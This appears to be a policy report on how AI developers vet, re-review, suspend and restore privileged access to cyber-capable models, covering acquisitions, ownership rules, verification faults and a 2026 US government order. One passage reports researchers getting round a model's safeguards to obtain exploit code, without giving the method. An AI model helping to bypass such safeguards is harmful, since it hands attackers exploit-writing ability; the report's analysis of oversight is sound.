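The cutoff never took effect, and on November 12 OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build at the end of the month. On December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI credited technical progress by both teams and stronger protections on how customers can use its models and their outputs.

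In just over three months, SpaceX went from a buyer OpenAI could not trust with its next model to one that could offer that model to customers. SpaceX's record did not change in that time, so the terms, the safeguards or OpenAI's commercial interests must have changed, but outsiders cannot tell which. The companies have not described the new protections, and Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) notes that they did not disclose the financial terms either.

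### Windsurf, cut off over a sale that never happened

Anthropic acted much faster in June 2025, when Windsurf, another coding tool, announced that it was losing nearly all its direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models. Anthropic gave less than a week's notice according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), and under five days according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. News had just leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion.

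Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that reports of OpenAI acquiring Windsurf were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," Kaplan said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted that, as far as anyone publicly knew, Windsurf was still independent.

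Windsurf's sale to OpenAI then fell through. Google hired Mohan and some of the research staff, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company in mid-July. By July 16 Windsurf's paid users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that acted | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Buyer | OpenAI, according to press reports | SpaceX, owner of xAI |
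| Stage of the sale | Reported, never completed | Completed two weeks earlier |
| Notice | Less than a week | 76 days |
| Main reason given | The buyer was a competitor | The buyer's companies had broken contracts |
| Outcome | Direct access returned after a different company bought it | New agreement before any cutoff |

Anthropic acted quickly because of a deal that never closed, which left Windsurf's users short of capacity. In both cases users could still connect to the models with their own API keys, so the model developers withdrew a supply arrangement but still let individual programmers buy from them directly.

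Customers have little legal protection when a provider cuts them off. Since September 2025, EU rules have let cloud customers switch providers on two months' notice, but The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that these rules do not protect a customer whose provider ends the service. An organization with privileged access would probably also have to rely on its contract.

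### When the buyer is a rival

Kaplan's reason was openly commercial. OpenAI's was about trust, but the buyer was a direct competitor whose owner had sued OpenAI. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, makes a case for both motives. It argues that the withdrawal would have strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, by removing a leading alternative. It also takes seriously the risk of distillation, in which someone trains one model on another model's answers. Cursor handles a large stream of model answers to programming tasks, and SpaceX could have used them to improve Grok. IDC notes that nobody had accused Cursor itself of misusing OpenAI's models.

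The commercial and security motives for refusing a rival overlap when the rival could use its access for distillation, copying the model's abilities into its own. The developer loses business whichever model is copied, but the public may be no worse off if it is an ordinary coding model. If the model writes exploits and the rival sells its copy without safeguards, attackers also gain a tool. A developer could therefore have an honest security reason for refusing a rival privileged access, even if it would refuse ordinary access mainly for commercial reasons.

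An outsider can look at whether the concern rests on conduct that others can check. OpenAI's did, since Musk had made the admission under oath. An outsider can also look at whether the measure reduces the stated risk. OpenAI's plan would have reduced that risk only in part, because programmers using their own keys would still have received OpenAI's answers inside an editor that SpaceX owned. IDC argues that OpenAI would at least have had a direct contract with each of those programmers and a better chance of tracing misuse.

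The most useful sign would be how the developer treats a buyer that has the same record but is not a competitor, or a competitor with a clean record. Neither case is public. Anthropic's decision to stay with Cursor does not settle the question, because Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It was reportedly paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*. IDC suggests this relationship explains why Anthropic treated Cursor more gently than Windsurf.

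OpenAI's concern about contract violations was probably sincere, since the company had evidence to support it. Its commercial interests probably influenced the reversal too, although public accounts of how they did so are only guesses. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's suggestion that OpenAI wanted revenue from a popular tool before going public.

A developer could make its decisions about privileged partners more credible by writing down, before any particular acquisition, what it would ask of a new owner, and by having someone who isn't responsible for product sales make the decisions. The US government already helps review applicants for Anthropic's top tier, and its officials have no coding product to protect from competition. They would be well placed to object if Anthropic tried to cut off a power company's security team because one of Anthropic's rivals had invested in the company.

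### When the review should begin

Seventy-six days is a reasonable time for a coding company to replace a supplier, but if misuse can take a week or less, it is far too long to leave an exploit-writing model with an owner the developer distrusts. A developer can avoid both a rushed decision and a long exposure by starting its review before the sale closes. SpaceX's announcement in April came nearly four months before the closing in August, and Anthropic aims to review a new Red Team application in two weeks.

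Unlike most triggers for re-review, a change of control often has a date that the partner knows in advance. A contract could require the partner to notify the developer when it signs an agreement to sell, and require the developer to keep the news confidential. The developer could then question the buyer and reach a decision by the day the sale closes. If the sale collapses, as Windsurf's did, the partner keeps its access and the developer has wasted some reviewers' time.

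Triggering a new review only when a partner's ownership changes would still miss other relevant changes. SpaceX and Cursor said in April that they were working closely together, and they released Grok 4.5 together in July, before SpaceX owned Cursor. A privileged partner in Cursor's position might already be sharing model output with its future owner. Google hired Windsurf's leaders without buying the company, and a security firm that lost its chief executive and senior testers that way would need a new review as much as one that had been sold. A developer could ask partners to report any joint work that gives another company access to the approved team's output, and the departure of the people named in the application.

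### The 50% ownership rule

Anthropic bars some customers because of who owns them, regardless of what they have done. It already refused to sell in certain countries, including China, but companies from those countries kept getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to any organization whose ownership puts it under control from one of those countries, wherever it operates. This includes organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there.

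Anthropic's main argument is that a government can legally compel a company under its control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, largely regardless of what the company's employees want. By the same argument, a sale matters even if every employee stays. The testers who passed Anthropic's checks last month may be just as honest today, but their new parent company may be unable to refuse an order to hand over their work.

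Anthropic also wants to stop such companies from distilling its models and competing with American and allied firms, so the ownership rule has a commercial purpose too. It is still harder to apply selectively than a case-by-case judgment, because a percentage threshold doesn't depend on the developer's opinion of the buyer. But it also excludes harmless companies, such as a well-run security firm in Singapore with a Chinese parent and a spotless record.

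An investor with 45% of the shares and the right to appoint most of the directors would fall below the rule's percentage threshold but could still control the company, so the rule's wider wording about control should cover this case. Anthropic can apply the percentage using a list of owners, but it would need to read the shareholders' agreement to apply the wider wording.

### A share sale one level up

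Indirect ownership is harder to follow. Suppose Anthropic approves a testing firm for Red Team Access. Its founders own 20% of the shares, and a holding company in Luxembourg owns the other 80%. A Shanghai company owns 40% of the holding company, and European investors own the rest.

The Shanghai company owns 40% of the holding company, which owns 80% of the testing firm, so it indirectly owns 32% of the testing firm. In January, one of the European investors sells the Shanghai company another 25% of the holding company. The Shanghai company now owns 65% of the holding company and indirectly owns 52% of the testing firm, which puts the firm over Anthropic's ownership limit.

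The result can depend on how the reviewer counts indirect ownership. Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives the share of the profits that reaches the distant owner. The US Treasury's sanctions office instead counts everything a company owns as the sanctioned owner's if that owner holds at least half of the company. The table shows the results of both methods for the testing firm, given different purchases by the Shanghai company.

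| Shanghai company's share of the holding company | Its share of the testing firm, by multiplying | Its share of the testing firm, by following control |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 0% |
| 55% | 44% | 80% |
| 65% | 52% | 80% |

The methods give different results in the middle row. Multiplying the stakes gives 44%, which is under the limit, but the Shanghai company owns a majority of the holding company, which owns a majority of the testing firm, so it can choose who runs both. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method. Its wording about control would probably bar the firm in that row, which suggests that following control is the better method for this purpose.

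Anthropic would have trouble learning of the January sale. The founders still own 20% of the testing firm, and the holding company still owns 80%. The shares sold were in a company that has no contract with Anthropic and may never have heard of the Cyber Verification Program. The testing firm's managers might not find out until weeks later, or until a new director arrives.

Other sources of ownership information are incomplete. Journalists followed the sale of Cursor for months, but few would report on a 25% stake in a private holding company. A monthly search of the business registry would find the testing firm's entry unchanged after that stake was sold. Public registers of ultimate owners may be no better, since the British one listed an owner as a resident of "Heaven". In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners to FinCEN, so American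 reviewers have less ownership data to consult than lawmakers intended.

The application may not help detect a change of ownership either. Anthropic's list of evidence for applicants doesn't include a chart of owners, so its file on the firm might not show who the earlier owners were. OpenAI's requirement to correct out-of-date answers may not cover ownership, which is not one of the main headings on its intake form. OpenAI may collect owners' names in its initial Know Your Business check, but its public guides don't say that it will repeat the check.

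A developer could ask each organization for a chart of everyone who holds more than, say, a quarter of it at any level, and ask an officer to confirm the chart every year. In the example, the first chart would have listed the Shanghai company's 40% stake in the holding company, so the reviewer would have known which block of shares to watch. The firm could then get a written promise from the holding company to report any sale that takes an investor past half.

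### The thief who came with Court Ventures

A sale can also bring unsuitable users to a reputable buyer. In March 2012 the credit bureau Experian bought Court Ventures, a company that sold access to public records. One of its existing customers was Hieu Minh Ngo, a Vietnamese man who had opened an account by posing as a private investigator. Through the account, Ngo could search another company's database, US Info Search, which held the Social Security numbers and birth dates of about 200 million Americans. He sold the results to identity thieves.

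Ngo's searches continued after the purchase. The security journalist Brian Krebs, who broke the story in 2013, reported that the monthly payments came by wire transfer from Singapore, which was odd for someone claiming to be an American investigator. Experian learned of the fraud from the US Secret Service. Tony Hadley, an Experian executive, told a Senate committee in December 2013 that the company had not had all the information it needed to vet Court Ventures fully before the purchase, and that it learned of the problem about nine months afterward. Agents arrested Ngo in February 2013, and a court later sentenced him to 13 years in prison.

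Court Ventures had checked Ngo badly, and Experian checked Court Ventures, but neither check led anyone to look at Ngo again. Although Experian said that Ngo never reached its own credit files, it owned the business that was taking his payments. If Experian had asked Court Ventures' customers to prove their identity again, starting with those who could search Social Security numbers, it would have had a good chance of catching Ngo in its first weeks of ownership.

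AI partners could take on new staff and clients in the same way. If an approved company on Anthropic's Team plan buys a competitor and adds its staff to the account, they all get relaxed safeguards that day. A testing firm with approval to serve clients could buy a smaller firm and take over its client list, including clients whose claims to own their systems nobody has confirmed. A change-of-control rule would not apply in either case, because the approved organization is the buyer and keeps its name and owners. A developer that wants to know about these purchases must also ask partners to report them, at least when the acquired staff or clients will share the access.

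### What cleared defense contractors must report

US defense contractors cleared to handle classified information have had to report on their ownership for decades. Under the National Industrial Security Program's rules, which DCSA enforces for most of them, a contractor must report a change of ownership, including a transfer of shares that affects control, and any change in its key managers. It must also file a certificate about foreign interests and report material changes to its answers.

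The certificate covers much smaller stakes than Anthropic's rule. A contractor with shares must disclose any foreign person who directly or indirectly owns 5% or more of any class of them. It must also answer questions about foreign directors, foreign debts and income from abroad, because a lender or a large customer can have influence without owning anything. If the contractor begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, it must tell the government then, name the buyer and propose a way to limit the buyer's influence. The government therefore learns of the sale while it can still shape the terms. OpenAI's published right to leave Cursor, by contrast, took effect only after the change of ownership.

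Foreign ownership does not necessarily end the clearance. The government can choose among measures that depend on how much power the foreign owner has:

| Foreign owner's position | Usual measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but cannot appoint a director | Board resolution | The board formally commits to keep the owner away from classified information |
| Can appoint a director but does not control the company | Security control agreement | The owner keeps a voice in the business, and an approved outside director joins the board |
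| Controls the company | Special security agreement | Approved outside directors oversee security, and the most sensitive information can require a further government finding |
| Controls the company but gives up its say in running it | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared American citizens exercise nearly all the owner's voting rights |

An AI developer could not copy the stricter measures. A foreign parent may accept a proxy agreement to keep a subsidiary's defense contracts, which could be most of the subsidiary's income, but it would be very unlikely to give up control to keep access to a model. The government also has inspectors who can visit the company to check whether the separation is real.

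The lighter measures would transfer more easily. A new owner could agree in writing not to see the approved team's prompts, exploits or findings, and the partner could keep that team in a workspace that no one from the parent can join. If the owner refused even these limits, the developer would have good reason to end the access. The limits would suit a partner whose new owner is a rival with no record of misconduct, but they would not satisfy Anthropic's rule on unsupported regions, which has no published exception for majority-owned companies that accept them.

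## How access is narrowed, suspended, ended and restored

A defense contractor that gains a foreign owner can often keep its clearance under new conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI have also reserved the right to use graduated responses when a partner no longer qualifies. But they publish very little about which response fits which problem, or about what a partner can do once it has lost access.

### What the contracts allow

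Under the "Additional Actions" clause in the August version of its contract, OpenAI may ask for more documents or assurances, make continued access depend on new requirements or limits, suspend access, or end it without a refund. It may do whatever it thinks necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect its services "or its business". The last phrase allows for commercial reasons, so OpenAI could remove a partner that had done nothing wrong and whose security had not weakened. A false answer on the intake form also breaches the customer's main agreement with OpenAI, which probably gives OpenAI grounds to end the customer's ordinary access too.

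In its public guide, Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Losing a SOC 2 report or changing owners would not violate a policy, so the guide gives no clear ground for removing a partner in either case. Anthropic's service terms give it broader powers to suspend, change or end any customer's access to a program, and they do not mention misuse.

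Moving a partner to a lower tier can be nearly as effective as ending its access, because both companies' tests found that models in the lower tiers complete few advanced hacking tasks. If a partner's certified testers leave, a developer can move the partner down a tier, which removes most of the exploit writing but keeps help with incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic gives applicants for its higher tiers access to the lower one while it reviews them, but its guide doesn't promise the same to an existing partner under review.

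The published rules give a partner few rights after a decision:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | No minimum period in the August contract | "With notice, if any", as the program's own terms specify |
| Reasons | None promised to organizations; individuals who fall short on account security or their plan get a notice | None promised in the guide |
| Appeal | No procedure in the August contract; support staff can't override a verification result | No procedure in the guide |
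| Applying again | Individuals can, with no guarantee of approval | Refused applicants can after seven days |
| Money | No refund | Not covered in the guide |
| Work in progress | Individuals keep their accounts and existing chats | Refused applicants keep the public models and any tier they already hold |

Cursor, an ordinary customer, would have had about two and a half months to find another supplier when OpenAI decided to end its contract. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules for privileged access include a notice period like that. Anthropic's partners may know more about their notice period than outsiders do, because the company shows applicants the program terms before they accept them and lets them download a copy.

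Suppose Anthropic ended the hypothetical eight-person testing firm's access, then let it reapply on the same terms as a refused applicant. The firm would wait seven days, then about two weeks for a Red Team review, then about a week for the separate approval to serve clients. The total would be about four weeks if Anthropic met its targets, but in early December it was missing its target for Red Team reviews. Getting Mythos through a cloud provider takes about five more business days. The firm could keep testing by other means, but it might have promised a client results that depended on the model.

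A removed partner may also hold a list of unrepaired flaws in other companies' products. The developer has a strong interest in the partner reporting them, whatever the reason for the removal, but neither company's public rules cover this. A developer could block new requests to the restricted model but let the partner keep its findings and a contact at the developer until the partner has told every affected maker about the flaws.

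### Removals that nobody has announced

There appears to be no public case of a named organization that lost privileged access because it failed a later check. The programs are less than a year old, so this may mean that few partners have become unsuitable. Developers may also have removed some without announcing it, or may never have rechecked their partners.

Developers have decent reasons not to name partners they remove. Announcing that a hospital had lost access over weak security would show criminals where to try next, and a testing firm could lose its clients over a mistake. Developers could avoid this by reporting each quarter how many partners had their access narrowed, suspended, ended or restored, with the general reason for each. Officials already publish quarterly figures on security clearances, and outsiders can learn a fair amount from them despite their gaps.

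In the public cases, people and organizations lost access even though they had met their obligations. In June, the US government changed who could use two of Anthropic's models. In August, OpenAI found a fault in its own checks.

### When the check itself was faulty

On August 19, 2026, users who had passed OpenAI's verification began reporting that their Daybreak Blue access had disappeared. In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, several wrote that they had received no warning and were being prompted to start verification again. One had been approved eight days earlier, and another had been using the access for more than a month. OpenAI replied that a technical issue had affected "a limited set of users", who would need to verify again, and that it had emailed them instructions.

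OpenAI later apologized and blamed a fault in its own verification process, writing, "This was our error." It has not described the fault, so outsiders can't tell whether the first check approved people it should have refused or only failed to establish that those it approved were eligible. In either case, OpenAI could no longer rely on the approvals, although nothing about the holders had changed.

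Verifying again did not work for everyone. Some users wrote that they had passed Persona's ID check but OpenAI's page still marked them as failed, and that they could not try again after three attempts. The fullest account is *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), by the user who had held access for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that a technical fault at OpenAI had caused the loss and told the user to reapply. The new check found the user ineligible, and support staff said they could not restore the earlier result or change the new one.

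People who got their access back without trouble had little reason to post, so the thread can't show how often the second check went wrong. Some of the refusals may have been correct. But users have reported similar trouble after other kinds of removal. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026), a user reported losing access on July 7 only because a paid plan had lapsed, and then being unable to regain it. OpenAI's email had told the user to contact support about errors, but support replied that it couldn't override the result. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user reported having had access since April with a work address that could not meet a new security rule. The user opened a personal account on OpenAI's advice, passed the ID check and was still refused.

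In the model above, mistakes at entry are separate errors affecting about one partner in 200, but a fault in the software can make hundreds of approvals unsound on the same day. A developer can find the affected accounts only if it has recorded which version of the check each one passed. OpenAI evidently could identify them, since it left other accounts alone.

Rechecking partners also creates errors. Suppose a developer reviews its 200 partners after a year, when about 190 still qualify and 10 do not, and the review is as accurate as the entry check in the model. It would catch 8 of the 10 unsuitable partners and wrongly reject 19 suitable ones, so about 70% of the partners it removed would still qualify. Reviewers should be more accurate with partners they have known for a year. If they wrongly rejected only 2% of suitable partners, they would remove about 4 of them along with the 8 unsuitable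 ones.

Allowing several attempts helps if failures are random. With a 10% chance of a wrongful rejection each time, only one suitable applicant in 1,000 would fail three times in a row. But if the same bug or unusual document causes every failure, the third attempt will fail too. A person then has to review the case, and OpenAI's support staff had no power to act.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A US official confirmed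 to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Vetting partner organizations had not solved this problem, since a developer may know the citizenship of the applicant but not of anyone else on the team. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they now need internal controls on the nationality of their AI users.

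The dispute was over a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, agreed after reviewing an analysis of the research. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action, according to The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

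| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 12 | The order arrives, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| June 26 | The government clears Mythos 5 for selected US organizations, and OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to a small group |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
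| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |
| September | The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing Mythos 5 |

The order did not mention Mythos Preview, the older model that about 200 Glasswing organizations could use, according to Techzine. Cisco and Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, confirmed that they kept access to it. The government's order therefore shut down a public model with strong filters but left available one that Anthropic had considered too risky to distribute widely.

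ENISA fared worse, losing a place in Glasswing that Anthropic had offered it but it had not yet taken up. At the start of June the two sides were still agreeing the conditions, an ENISA spokesperson said in an article by The Next Web. After the order, ENISA learned that access was no longer possible. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the export rule, "not merit", determined who kept access.

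The first organizations to regain Mythos 5 were American. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed its release to "certain trusted partners". A source told Reuters that there were more than 100 partners, including many of the largest US companies. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) says the administration had not revealed how it would choose them. A European partner that had passed Anthropic's checks on the same evidence as an American one now had to wait.

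The wait for access could be long. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organizations after Fable 5 returned, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By the time ENISA, the EU agency, was testing Mythos 5 in September, Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

Fable 5 came back with tighter restrictions. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster reports of misuse and computing capacity for joint research. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick describing two weeks of work to ensure "alignment" between the model and US interests.

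Anthropic lost a permission without being told exactly why, and regained it by accepting new conditions. Partners that it suspended would be in a similar position. Anthropic argued that a government should block a model only through a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. Governments should meet a higher standard than companies, since a company's customers can usually buy elsewhere. But few companies sell models as capable as these, so a defender that Anthropic suspends would have a good claim to at least a clear reason.

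### Government approval of customers

OpenAI told the government about GPT-5.6 before releasing it and agreed to start with a small group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the group as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Sam Altman, the chief executive, was blunter in a memo to staff, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (quoted in Park, 2026, *The Federal Gate*). About 20 customers got the preview, and OpenAI did not name them.

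OpenAI accepted this as the quickest way to a wide release but objected to it as a "long-term default", saying it kept the best tools from many people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI chooses the customers for its own restricted models, but in April it had similarly rejected the idea of a central authority deciding who gets to defend themselves.

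The restriction lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth". Quartz (2026) reported that the arrangement went further than the voluntary review process President Trump had set up on June 2, which covered testing before release.

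There is a reasonable case for government involvement, since intelligence agencies may know that a respectable company works for a hostile state, which no certificate would reveal. But a partner can't prepare for a list that officials draw up in private, as it could for published requirements. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defense think tank RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those left out. It contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, a public law that sets out officials' powers to demand access to a model for evaluation.

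The June events also showed that approval from both Anthropic and OpenAI does not fully protect a security team against losing access. For several days at the end of June, most organizations could use neither company's newest model, because the same government had restricted both. Older models remained available, which limited the harm.

### When to suspend first and ask later

An attacker with a stolen login can have a working exploit within a day, so a developer that waits for certainty before suspending access will often act too late, but suspending on suspicion will cut off honest defenders. The better choice depends on how likely the suspicion is to be right and how much harm would result from an attacker keeping access for another day or a defender losing it for a day.

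Suppose a warning arrives about an approved account, and the developer can either suspend it now or spend a day asking questions first. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *H* the harm a misuser could do in that day, and *C* the cost to an honest partner of losing a day. Suspending first is better when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means that *H*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

In the earlier example of a small access program, the software flagged two unsuitable partners and four suitable ones, so *p* is a third. Suspension then makes sense if a day of misuse would do more than twice as much harm as a day without the model. If 96% of warnings were false, as in the bank example, a day of misuse would have to do more than 24 times as much harm.

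For exploit-writing tiers, the harm from misuse could easily be that much greater than the harm from losing a day of access, which usually means that a scheduled penetration test starts late. For the lower tiers, the comparison can go the other way. A hospital's security team may be using the model that night to work out what an intruder has done to its systems, and that work can't wait. An attacker with Defense Access or Blue gains fairly little over what the public models offer. So a developer should normally suspend exploit-writing access at once but phone the organization before suspending the lower tiers, unless it knows that someone has stolen the login. Anthropic's automatic shutoff over seat limits doesn't distinguish between tiers.

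The June order probably did modest harm to defenders. Mythos 5 had been out for three days when it was shut off, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and some of the most important operators still had the preview. A similar order in December would affect far more teams, because they have had months to build the restricted models into their routines. It would not affect attackers who rely on open models, like many of those behind the autumn's attacks.

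Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* suggests that companies plan for sudden withdrawals by using open models they can own, or by avoiding the newest models altogether. Avoiding the newest models makes sense for a bank's customer service but less for its security team, which wants the newest model because attackers may soon have something similar. A security team could instead keep an open model installed as a substitute, practice responding to an incident with it once or twice a year, and store its findings where it can still open them during a suspension. One user affected by OpenAI's fault in August reported that Codex returned an error when they tried to open old chats, even though OpenAI had not deleted the chats.

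Developers can make a suspension less disruptive without delaying it. They could give the partner a reason the same day, name someone who can reverse the suspension, set a date for a final decision, and leave lower-tier access running while they investigate. Someone outside the team that made the decision should hear any appeal, since a separate legal review caught errors in the government's cases against clearance holders.

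If a partner's own managers are under suspicion, the developer could tell them only that their access is suspended, and give the full evidence to whoever hears the appeal. Explaining exactly what its monitoring had caught would show the managers how to avoid notice next time.
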